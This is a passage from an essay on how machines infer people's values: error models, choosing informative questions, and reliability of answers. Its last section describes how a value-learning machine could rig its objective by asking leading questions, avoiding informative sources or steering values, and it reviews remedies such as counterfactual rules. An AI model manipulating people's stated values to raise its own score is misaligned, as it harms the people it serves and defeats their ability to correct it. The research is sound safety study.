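Here D measures how far the machine's model is from her real behaviour, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant *c* is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to values. If D halves, the limit on the error halves too, so work on better models of people reliably helps.

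The assumption, *strong log-concavity*, roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, it does not become more attractive again as that reward rises further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues believe that many natural biases satisfy this assumption, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

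The 60% example satisfies it if the bias is a constant push towards B and the gap lies within a fixed range, but the machine still gets the sign wrong. The theorem limits the error only in proportion to how wrong the model is, and in that example the model is very wrong.

The limit can also be loose for particular biases. If the person is mistaken about the effects of her actions, the limit on D grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for people who plan far ahead, even if their mistakes are slight.

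Hong and colleagues tested how large the errors are in practice. They first simulated people crossing three small lava grids to reach either a distant goal, whose value had to be inferred, or a nearer stopping point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too much about immediate rewards. In both cases, small differences between the model and the behaviour caused only small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

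They then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the machine had to infer where the pad was. The ten human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were skilled pilots could be badly wrong about where they were heading. The researchers trained a system to imitate the players, then moved the machine's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position fell as the model got closer to the imitation.

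This is better evidence than the simulations, but the experimenters could record how people failed at the task only because they had set its goal themselves. Nobody can record how residents fail to express their true views on maternity units without first knowing what those views are.

The two groups disagree partly because they ask different questions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function, and they measure error by the difference between its parameters and the true ones. Skalse and Abate object that real data rarely identify a single reward function, and that two functions can have almost the same parameters and still rank all policies in opposite orders. They allow any reward function and look for the worst case. Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result therefore fits cases where the form of a person's values is already known and the machine only has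 to estimate a few quantities.

### When a known bias helps

The judge who was wrong 90% of the time was still useful, because the machine could reverse her answers. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that errors can also be informative in other ways. A perfectly rational person who prefers A to B always picks A, however slight her preference. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks A 52% of the time if she prefers it by 0.1, and more than 99.9% of the time if she prefers it by 10, so the machine can use how often she errs to infer how strongly she prefers A.

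Chan and his co-authors simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They used simulated people because they could check the inferred values only if they already knew the true ones. They told the machine the kind and strength of each bias and tested it on 20 small random decision problems. With the longest records of behaviour, the machine could infer more about a person's values from seven of the eight kinds of irrationality than from perfect rationality. This comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder.

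In a driving simulation, a machine tried to infer which of four sets of values a driver had. The sets differed in how much she cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever her values were, so the machine learned almost nothing, and its probability for the correct set stayed at about 25%. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if she cared a lot about speed. After watching her, the machine gave the correct set a typical probability of about 50%.

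These benefits disappear if the machine assumes the wrong kind of bias. When Chan and colleagues had it treat every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its initial beliefs, so it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour. Using the wrong model harmed the machine's inferences far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because a more distant one lay beyond her planning horizon. The machine concluded that the distant reward could not be worth much more to her.

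The machine could avoid most of this damage with an imperfect model. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength, or even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, still worked much better than the Boltzmann model. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that improving the model helps, but it gives no guidance when nobody knows which kind of bias a person has.

### Options the person never considered

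A machine can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing among. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A machine that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. But she saw only one packet, so her purchase is not evidence of which of the two she would prefer.

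In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends on the value of every alternative, so the machine has to assume what the alternatives were. Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava. They varied the routes the person could choose from and the routes the machine assumed she could choose from, with 24 trials for each kind of mismatch. The table gives the average loss compared with a machine given her real options.

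| Machine's list of her options | Does her real list contain the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.228 |
| Partly different | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, so most mistakes about the options did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In that row, the person may have only bad routes available and pick the least bad one. If the machine's list contains that route and several better ones, she appears to have chosen the worst route on the list. The machine then infers that she likes long journeys through lava, when she actually dislikes them.

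The first two rows cancel exactly, so a mistaken list can help as often as it harms. Freedman and colleagues prove that this cancellation must happen if the person would make the same choice from either list and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not.

They suggest that, when in doubt, designers should assume the person considered a long list of options, because this makes the disasters in the last row less likely. The peanut example shows the limits of this advice, since the machine's list there is already too long. The loss in such cases was smaller on average, but not zero. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and never thought of one that avoided the lava altogether. The machine wrongly assumed she had considered and rejected that route, and lost 0.666 as a result.

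The same mistake can occur with direct questions. A resident who approves the merger may have compared it only with leaving the three units as they are. If the machine assumes that she also considered keeping two units open, it will take her approval as evidence against that compromise.

### Learning how a person errs

The machine could try to learn the error model as well as the values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means it cannot learn both from behaviour alone, so every method has to add assumptions or another kind of data.

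One approach is to give the machine a short list of possible biases. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning. The method can work because the list excludes strange possibilities, such as a person who always chooses what they want least. If the person's real bias is also missing from the list, the machine's model of human error will still be wrong.

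Another approach starts by assuming that the person is roughly rational, then adjusts the planner to fit her behaviour. This favours R over −R from the beginning. It would not help the machine in the 60% example if the machine had only those answers, because they also fit a rational person who prefers B.

The machine could also study the person's errors on some tasks and assume that she makes the same ones on others. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues investigated learning a person's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that learning the error model and the values in separate steps ran into significant practical challenges. According to Chan and colleagues, the method gained very little over the Boltzmann model. Shah's team attributed the small gain to their neural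 network, which was less reliable than exact planning.

In a simple version of this idea, the machine gets the extra data by swapping the order of the options. Suppose the person in the 60% example is biased towards whichever option comes second, and the machine has always put B second. If it now puts A second, the bias adds 1.41 to the apparent gap instead of subtracting it, and she picks A 92% of the time. The average of the two apparent gaps, −0.41 and 2.41, is 1, which is her true preference.

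This works only because the designer has decided that the order of the options is not part of what she values, and has assumed that the bias is equally strong in both directions. If her bias is towards B's familiar name, changing the order does not correct for it. A machine could hide the names, but someone would first have to decide that the name should not count. For a charity or a political party, the name may be a good reason for her choice.

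Recent work deals with particular kinds of error, such as an evaluator's unknown beliefs, which Lang and Forré's covering models address. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a 2020 method that infers a person's values together with her mistaken beliefs about how the world works.

People may also change while the machine is observing them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning about human error treat behaviour as fixed over time, whereas someone new to a task improves with practice. A machine with a fixed model might mistake a beginner's early errors for preferences. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises research on imperfect demonstrators for assuming that errors are temporary and will clear up with more data. Its example of a lasting error is confirmation bias, which in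 learning experiments makes people respond more strongly to feedback that favours their choices. A machine that relies on errors fading will be wrong about someone with such a bias.

Even a complete record of how her answers change would not show which ones express her values. The 60% example depends on the normative assumption that her preference on reflection is the true one and her usual answers are biased. A machine could apply this assumption by asking her to think again and giving more weight to her later answers.

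Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply relying on people's own assessments of their rationality. They cite experiments in which the order of questions changed what people said about their values. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after the experimenters argued for one of the answers. If a person reflects twice and reaches opposite conclusions, the machine needs a further assumption about which conclusion to count.

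## How seeking informative questions can select unreliable answers

A machine that can choose its own questions usually needs fewer of them than one that learns from whatever answers it happens to receive. If a person has time for only fifteen questions, designers have good reason to let the machine pick the ones it expects to learn most from. But what it expects to learn depends on its model of how people make errors. If that model is wrong, the machine may pick the questions that the person answers badly.

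### Scoring a question

Engineers call this method active learning. The machine holds a probability distribution over possible objectives. It scores each question it could ask, asks the one with the highest score, updates the distribution on the answer, and repeats.

The usual score is the *expected information gain*, which relies on entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If the possible answers have probabilities p, their entropy is H = −Σ p · log₂ p, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a yes that is 90% likely has 0.47 bits, and a certain answer has none. With θ standing for the person's objective, as before, the score is

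information gain = H(answer) − E_θ[H(answer | θ)].

The first term is the machine's uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, given her objective. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the unpredictability that comes from her values, which equals the expected fall in the entropy of the machine's distribution over objectives.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) explains the two terms with illustrative figures for a game of 20 Questions, in which a language model has to identify a famous person. For the question of whether the person is European, the first term is 0.97 and the second 0.17, so the gain is 0.80 bits. For the question of whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, the terms are 0.89 and 0.88, so the gain is only 0.01 bits. The model cannot predict either answer, but learning that the person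 is Barack Obama would settle the first question and leave the second a guess. Most earlier methods for language models assumed that θ fixes the answer, which makes the second term zero and the two questions look almost equally good.

Information gain measures only how much an answer reduces uncertainty, so a bit about someone's taste in butter counts as much as a bit about whether a plan would harm her. The value of information depends instead on the decision that the answer might change.

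### Two nearly identical options

A popular alternative, *volume removal*, scores a question by how much probability the answer should remove from the distribution. For a question with two options it comes to

1 − P(first)² − P(second)²,

where the probabilities are the machine's predictions of her answer. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the machine thinks both answers equally likely, whatever the reason.

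*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that needs to learn how fast its user wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be her favourite. Volume removal leads it to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question splits the range in half, but she can hardly answer it. The paper also proves that a question with identical options always gets the maximum score under volume removal. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tended to stop at some other question before reaching one with identical options.

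The robot could split the range at the same point by asking about 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second. Suppose each metre per second away from her ideal speed reduces the value by one unit, and she answers according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

| Question | Chance that someone whose ideal is 2 picks the nearer speed | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1? | 55% | 0.5 | 0.007 bits |
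| 2.5 or 7.5? | 99% | 0.5 | 0.74 bits |

Information gain is higher for the second question because the robot cannot predict her answer and she can give it easily. The second term of the score already accounts for difficulty, so a separate rule is unnecessary.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two scores on people. Fifteen participants trained a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve trained a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, each comparing two movements. They rated the information-gain questions as easier than the volume-removal questions in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer indistinguishable pairs among the information-gain questions. At the end of those tasks, they saw one movement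 based on what the machine had learned from each set of answers, and they significantly preferred the one based on information gain (p < 0.05).

The study was small, and the researchers had first asked participants to rank the features of each task to encourage consistent answers. Still, the final comparison matters more than the ratings of ease because it suggests that the machine also learned more about people's preferences from easier questions.

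The machine in these experiments chooses each question without planning the ones after it. In 2019 the researchers claimed that this method was guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence of questions. They withdrew it in a longer paper, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), because the mathematical property the claim relied on does not hold when each question depends on earlier answers.

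### When the machine misjudges what is hard

In the speed example, the machine can identify which question is hard because the difficulty comes from two options being close in value. The Boltzmann formula describes only that kind of difficulty. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person.

Suppose a machine can ask the resident who is considering the maternity merger one of two yes-or-no questions. It can ask whether she would want a night ambulance if the merger went ahead, or whether she would be glad of the merger in five years.

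| | Night ambulance | Glad in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's probability of yes | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy the machine assumes | 95% | 90% |
| Her real accuracy | 95% | 55% |
| Information gain the machine expects | 0.30 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Real information gain | 0.30 bits | 0.007 bits |

For the ambulance question, the machine assigns probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 to her saying yes. That prediction has an entropy of 0.58 bits, of which 0.29 would remain even given what she wants, so the expected gain is about 0.3 bits. The expected gain from the merger question is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so the machine asks that one. But if her answer to it is right only 55% of the time, 0.993 bits of entropy remain even given the truth, and the real gain is 0.007 bits.

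The machine then assigns a probability of 90% to an answer when only 55% is justified. Suppose acting on the answer is worth 10 if it is right and −20 if it is wrong, and doing nothing is worth 0. Before asking, the machine would do nothing, because acting either way has an expected value of −5. After asking, it calculates that acting will gain 7 on average, but acting actually loses 3.5 on average. If the same stakes applied to the ambulance question, her answer would raise the expected value from 7 to 8.5. Good's theorem does not rule out the loss on the merger question, because the value of information in the theorem is calculated from the agent's own probabilities, which are wrong in this case.

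The machine is also unlikely to discover the mistake by asking more. It now expects to gain only 0.21 bits from repeating the merger question, so it moves on to the ambulance question. Bıyık and colleagues add a stopping rule that gives each question a penalty, and the machine stops asking once every question's penalty exceeds the information it expects to gain. If the penalty is 0.35 bits per question, the machine stops right after the merger answer.

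False confidence can also slow later learning. In a simulation, Bıyık and colleagues had a robot arm learn from demonstrations before it asked questions. It learned more slowly after three demonstrations than after one, though three were still better than none. They explain that the demonstrations in this task were of lower quality, so more of them concentrated the robot's beliefs further from the truth.

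### Why the top question is often an overrated one

The merger example assumes an unlucky error in the machine's model, but picking the question with the highest score makes such errors more likely to matter, even if the machine's estimates of reliability are right on average.

Suppose there are twenty types of question, all about claims to which the machine assigns a probability of 50%, and the person is right 75% of the time on every type. The machine has estimated her accuracy on each type from 75 checked answers, so each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Some estimates are too high and others too low. The machine asks the type with the highest estimate, which will average about 84%. It calculates that an answer will provide 0.37 bits of information, but her answers provide an average of 0.19. With a thousand types, the highest estimate would average about 91%, and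 the machine would calculate a gain of 0.57 bits but still get 0.19.

This alone does not make active learning worse than asking at random. If her true accuracy also varied between types, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the type with the highest estimate out of twenty would have, on average, an estimated accuracy of 88% and a true accuracy of 82%. The machine would be overconfident, but it would still have found a better question than a random one. The chosen questions would be worse than random ones only if the machine overestimated her accuracy most on the questions that get high scores for other reasons.

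A machine that seeks informative questions favors those about claims it is unsure of. At first it is unsure about everything, but it settles the easy matters, and those that remain are often ones where the evidence is mixed or the consequences are hard to trace. The person is likely to find these hard too, so their answers may be unreliable.

The Boltzmann formula treats a choice as easy whenever the options differ greatly in value. A machine that uses it to select questions will therefore favor comparisons such as one between two energy policies that would leave the next century very different. If the machine is uncertain which policy a person would value more, but assigns a high probability to a large difference, the formula predicts a reliable answer. The question then gets nearly the highest possible score for informativeness, even though the person may be guessing.

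Simulation results are less alarming, although none tests exactly this problem. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) reports that recommendations became only slightly worse when the assumed amount of noise in people's preferences was wrong. This is plausible for an error that affects all questions in the same way, because it need not have much effect on which question ranks first. Such an error resembles a wrong value of β, which Skalse and Abate found harmless to the inferred ranking. The merger example differs because the machine overrates only one of the two questions.

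In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared active learning, which selects informative questions, with random questioning. They tested both on simulated people who chose between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. When noise affected only the final answer and mattered most in close choices, a Bayesian form of active learning kept its advantage at high noise levels. The advantage mostly disappeared when the weights a person gave to different features varied between questions.

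In another test, the simulated people switched to entirely new preferences partway through. When the cases had ten features, active learning then did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it still chose questions based on the outdated answers. With five features, it was outperforming random questions again within about 20 comparisons. It also lost most of its advantage when people decided by if-then rules but the learner assumed that they added up weighted features. In most of these failures, active learning did about as well as random questioning.

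### Language models that choose their own questions

Language models can now write such questions in ordinary words. Choudhury and colleagues have a model generate possible answers, propose questions, estimate the information gain of each question and ask the one with the highest estimate. GPT-4o identified 86 of 100 celebrities in 20 Questions with this method, 64 when it used only the first term of the information gain, and 45 when the researchers simply asked it for a good question.

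They also tested the method on taste in films, asking each of 200 simulated users five multiple-choice questions. The full score led to better recommendations than simply asking the model for a question, but the first term alone did not. This supports the argument of Bıyık and his co-authors that a machine should avoid questions whose answers would be uncertain even if it knew the person's preferences.

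The method kept its benefit when a different language model played the user, so it tolerates some mismatch between the error model and the respondent. However, both models worked from the same kind of written profile, which already described the user's tastes, and a real person may have no such profile to consult. The method also discards any hypothesis under which her answers so far would be too unlikely, so it may discard the correct one if she gives an answer that it treats as very unlikely for someone with her true tastes.

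*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate a Bayesian agent that always asks the question with the highest expected gain. The training did not carry over to tasks it left out. Even if it had, a model that imitated the agent well would also copy the agent's mistakes about which answers to trust.

### What only close decisions reveal

A cautious designer might restrict the machine to questions that people answer reliably. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show what such a machine could miss. They study decisions that a machine observes, not answers to its questions, but their reasoning applies to both.

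In the paper's main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The evidence gives a probability *r* that the patient is having one. The loss from treating a patient who is not having one is *c*, and the loss from failing to treat a patient who is having one is 1 − *c*. The best rule is to treat whenever *r* is at least *c*. The single number *c* therefore represents the doctor's values, and every decision shows whether *c* is above or below *r*.

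If every patient is either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, a good doctor makes the same decisions whatever her c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can learn c from such cases, however many it observes. When there is uncertainty, a machine can learn c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely the cases fall near her threshold. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions are enough to learn c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If only a tenth as many fall near the threshold, it takes about 740. They also prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

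A machine that chooses questions by information gain already avoids the obvious cases, because it can predict the answers. The difficulty comes when it needs a precise value of the doctor's threshold, c. In Laidlaw and Russell's basic model, the doctor applies her threshold exactly. If her c is 0.31, she will treat a patient at 32% and not one at 30%, but a real doctor would be close to guessing in both cases.

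Suppose that her answers are reliable only when r is at least 0.1 away from her threshold c, and that the machine has narrowed c to between 0.2 and 0.4. Any question that could narrow the range further would use an r less than 0.1 away from some value c could still have, so her answer might be unreliable. A machine that asked only questions she was sure to answer reliably would have to stop there.

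For a single patient this does little harm. With these penalties, a wrong decision loses only the difference between r and c. If the machine uses 0.3 as the threshold, it loses at most 0.1, compared with at least 0.6 for an untreated heart attack. The merger is different because the whole decision depends on one trade-off. The resident may be sure that she would accept one extra hour of travel to prevent a death, but not a million. The plan requires about 1,000 hours for each death prevented, and easy questions may never establish whether she would accept that many.

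Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who systematically ignores some of the evidence, for example by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. A machine can still learn her c if it is told what she ignores. Under further conditions it can do so even without being told, but it then needs many more decisions. These results assume that she otherwise minimises expected cost and that the machine has a correct model of how the evidence relates to heart attacks. They therefore show that learning someone's values precisely requires close decisions, but not that close decisions are enough when the person is unreliable.

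They suggest that observing real decisions can also avoid a bias of direct questions, since people may judge an abstract description differently from a situation they experience. Researchers can do this with doctors, who make many similar decisions, but they have no comparable record of the resident deciding on maternity mergers.

### Making reliability part of the choice

One fix is for the machine to treat its estimate of her accuracy as uncertain. If it gives equal probability to 90% and 55% on the merger question, the average is 72.5% and the expected gain falls to 0.15 bits, so it asks about the ambulance first. Any probability above about 26% for the lower figure reverses the order. The same approach reduces the selection effect among the twenty types of question, because the machine can move extreme estimates towards the average. But the designer still has to include the true reliability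 among the possibilities the machine considers.

Another fix is to let people decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues gave simulated users an "About Equal" option. With their model's settings, a user picks it 46% of the time when two options are equally good and about 2% of the time when they differ by 5 units. Adding the option reduced wrong answers and usually made learning faster.

However, "about equal" describes her values, whereas "I don't know" means that she can't supply what the machine asked for. If the machine confused the two, it would conclude from her ignorance that two very different plans were equally good.

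Letting her answer "I don't know" can help a great deal if she recognises when she is guessing. Suppose she is right 55% of the time on the merger question because she has a 10% chance of knowing the answer and otherwise guesses. If she admits ignorance instead of guessing, the information gain rises from 0.007 bits to 0.1 bits, and the machine never assigns high confidence to a guess. The option doesn't help the patient who has never heard of a drug's fatal side effect, because she has no reason to think she is missing anything.

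Repeating questions can expose random errors. If the resident were 90% accurate and her errors were independent, two answers to the same question would match 82% of the time. At 55% accuracy they match about half the time. The machine could ask ten such questions twice, expect eight matching pairs, find five and lower its estimate. (In a kidney-allocation study that Keswani and colleagues cite, people departed from their usual answer to some repeated comparisons 10% to 18% of the time, and more often on difficult ones.)

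Asking a person the same question repeatedly exposes errors more easily than it removes them. If she answers a question with two options correctly 55% of the time, the machine would need about 160 independent answers for the majority to be right 90% of the time. Her answers may not be independent, because she may remember what she said before. Consistency is also weak evidence of accuracy, because a person who is wrong 90% of the time gives matching answers as often as one who is right 90% of the time.

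A machine could instead estimate reliability separately for each type of question. It can check past answers to factual questions against what happened, but it can't check answers about values this way, so it needs an indirect sign of their reliability. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that looks for such signs in a person's earlier teaching. The robot identifies which features of the task she taught well and which she left unclear, then asks about the unclear ones. This makes sense if she merely forgot to demonstrate a feature, but if she left it unclear because she has no definite view of it, the robot will concentrate its questions where her answers are least reliable.

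The machine can direct each question to the person best placed to answer it, such as a midwife for staffing or the resident for travel. But choosing the respondent with the highest estimated accuracy creates the same selection effect among people. Combining answers from many people reduces independent errors, but it also compounds any mistake the machine makes about their reliability. Suppose nine residents vote six to three that the region would be glad of the merger in five years. If each is right 55% of the time, independently of the others, a machine that started at 50% should now be about 65% sure. If it assumes that each is right 90% of the time, it will be more than 99% sure.

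The vote also makes sense only if the nine residents are answering the same question. If each says whether she herself would be glad, the three who say no may be right about themselves, and a machine that treats their answers as errors will ignore their values.

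## When the machine can influence the answer

A machine that chooses its questions also chooses how to word them, when to ask them and what to show the person first. In the examples so far, the resident's answer about the maternity merger was right with some fixed probability, no matter how the machine asked. But if her view is only partly formed, she may say yes to a question that opens with the two deaths prevented each year and no to one that opens with the 3,000 longer journeys.

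When the machine asks a person about her values, it may learn something about them, she may learn something about them herself, and she may form new ones. Good's theorem covers only the machine's learning. The other two effects are often welcome, since people do work out what they want by talking it over. But they also give the machine a way to get answers that suit it.

### A question that raises the score

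Suppose a person's values are equally likely to be easy or demanding to satisfy. A plan the machine makes for her actual values is worth 10 to her in the easy case and 6 in the demanding case, and a plan made for the wrong values is worth nothing. If the machine asks her a neutral question, she always gives the true answer, so the expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.

The machine could ask a leading question instead. Everyone with easy values answers "easy", and so do four in five people with demanding values, so 90% of the answers are "easy". If the machine treats the answer as settling its objective, it scores its plan by whichever values she names, and its expected score from asking the leading question is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

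The machine does better by its own score if it asks the leading question, but the person does worse. Half the time her values are easy and she gets 10. Another 10% of the time she has demanding values and says so, and she gets 6. The other 40% of the time she gets a plan worth nothing to her, so her average is 5.6.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, suggests that a machine could influence the answer by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or using a word in a slightly different sense from theirs. It could also choose its examples. People react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. A machine that has to generalise from simple cases could therefore ask about whichever one supports the conclusion that serves its goals.

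### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define this problem for a machine that learns its objective while already acting on it. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given everything the machine has done and observed. Averaging the reward functions with those probabilities gives the expected reward function, e(h), for a complete history *h*. The process is *unriggable* if

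Σ_h P(h | policy) · e(h)

is the same for every policy the machine could follow, from any point onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*. The leading question shows rigging, because it turns an even mixture of easy and demanding objectives into a mixture of 90% and 10%.

A stricter condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*. Here the objective depends only on facts about the environment, μ, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts:

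P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker scores 10 and succeeding as a doctor scores 1.

| What the child expects | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
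| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child can ask either one and learn a fact that it cannot change. In the last row, the child's choice of parent determines the career, so the child learns nothing by asking. In the middle row, both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but whenever they disagree, the child's objective still depends on which one it asked.

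Rigging can lead a machine to choose an action that lowers its score whichever reward function is correct. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the score by 1, whichever career is right. The child in the last row still asks her, because the child can then score 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would produce this kind of loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

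A riggable machine may also avoid asking. In a small simulated grid, both parents would have answered "doctor", and the machine could predict this. As long as it asked neither of them, it counted the banker's reward at half weight, so it went straight to the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct objective. Uncertainty about values was supposed to give the machine a reason to ask, but here it avoided asking because it scored higher while uncertain.

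Unriggable processes can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win earns the reward, so the process is unriggable. But the machine can expect more reward if it reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

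### Why a Bayesian machine would ask the neutral question

The leading question works only because the machine takes the answer at face value. Suppose instead that the person's values exist before the question and do not change, and that the machine correctly accounts for how its wording affects her answer. If she answers "easy" to the leading question, the machine's probability that her values are easy rises from 50% to 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. If she answers "demanding", the probability falls to zero. The average probability after the question is 0.9 × 0.556 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, the same as before it.

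This holds for any question:

Σ_answer P(answer) · P(values | answer) = P(values).

The principle is called *conservation of expected evidence*. A Bayesian machine can expect its beliefs to change, but not in a particular direction. It calculates that the leading question is worth 5.6 and the neutral one 8, so it asks the neutral one, whose answer is more informative.

Suppose a series of questions would lead almost anyone to say that they want a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure. If a machine can predict that answer, hearing it provides almost no information, so a machine that asks questions only to gain information has no reason to ask them. But if the machine's design treats the answer as permission, the machine can gain from the answer without learning anything, and it has a reason to ask because it can predict that the person will say yes.

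Armstrong extends the principle from evidence to values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". It requires that no action change the expected probability that a given set of values is correct. He then shows that this requirement is too weak, using a deliberately absurd example of a machine that assigns equal probability to cakes and deaths being what it should value. The machine can make three of one or one of the other, and before it acts, it will learn which one it can make three of. If it asks nothing, it will make three of that one, for an expected value of 1.5.

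Now suppose it expects a reliable source to tell it that the right option is the harder one. It would then make one of something it fully values, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the source would have left the overall probability of each option at 50%, as the reversed rule does in the chess example. Armstrong therefore requires the principle to hold given any fact *h*, such as which option is easier:

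E[P(values correct | h, action)] = P(values correct | h).

He does not know how to build a machine that satisfies this condition, and thinks it may be too strong to be useful.

### Where the Bayesian reply breaks down

In practice, the machine may not model its own influence. If it believes the leading question is neutral, it expects 8 from either wording and has no reason to prefer one. But developers who tried both wordings and kept the one with the higher recorded score would choose the leading question, because its recorded score is 9.6. Training can make the same selection automatically, so a machine can end up asking leading questions without planning to mislead.

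The person's values may also really change. Suppose the leading question changes the values of four in five people with demanding values, so that they now have easy ones. Their answers are then true, they are satisfied with the plan, and 9.6 is the correct score by their new values, though the score by their original values is still 5.6. Conservation of expected evidence does not rule this out, because it concerns beliefs about something that stays the same, so even a perfect Bayesian can expect to make someone easier to please.

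### Taking away the gain from influence

One remedy is to base the objective on something the machine cannot influence. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling a machine to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope an hour from now. The machine could write the contents itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the machine on, tampering with it does not increase the reward. For the merger, the objective could be the values that the resident would have stated to a neutral clerk.

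They tested such a counterfactual rule in the grid, treating the mother's answer as correct. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary machine asked the father because he was nearer. It scored 5.2 by its own measure, but its true score was 2.45. The machine with the counterfactual rule walked to the mother and scored 5.0.

This is harder than it looks in the grid, where the designers could stipulate whose answer was correct. For the resident, someone has to specify what a neutral clerk would ask, and she may have had no view to give. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This is a problem for deference, because people want to be able to correct a machine after seeing what it does.

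In his earlier paper, Armstrong proposes compensation. When the machine changes from one objective, u, to another, v, its score becomes

v − E(v) + E(u),

where E(v) is what it expects to score under v after the change, and E(u) is what it would expect under u if the change failed. In the leading-question example, the expected 10 or 6 cancels out, so the machine gains nothing by steering her towards "easy". It gains nothing by asking fairly either. *The limits of corrigibility*, an online essay, describes such methods as turning manipulation into a random walk at best.

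The essay illustrates why a random walk may still be a problem. A valet has to help an elderly billionaire choose a charity, but the billionaire has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good. The valet could stress administrative costs, animals, health or the billionaire's own community. Each emphasis fits those ideas, but each would produce a different kind of donor. Lying and threats are easy to rule out, but any way of explaining the charities will influence how the billionaire's values develop.

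In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes that the user ask the machine what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says that it wants her to believe something, she can tell it to stop, and hiding the aim would require elaborate lies. Another participant objects that an entirely honest machine with a skewed view of moral philosophy could explain its arguments so clearly that she adopts the same view, and her questions would reveal nothing wrong. Christiano accepts the risk, and replies that people who deliberate alone can also reach wrong answers.

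### Past, present or future preferences

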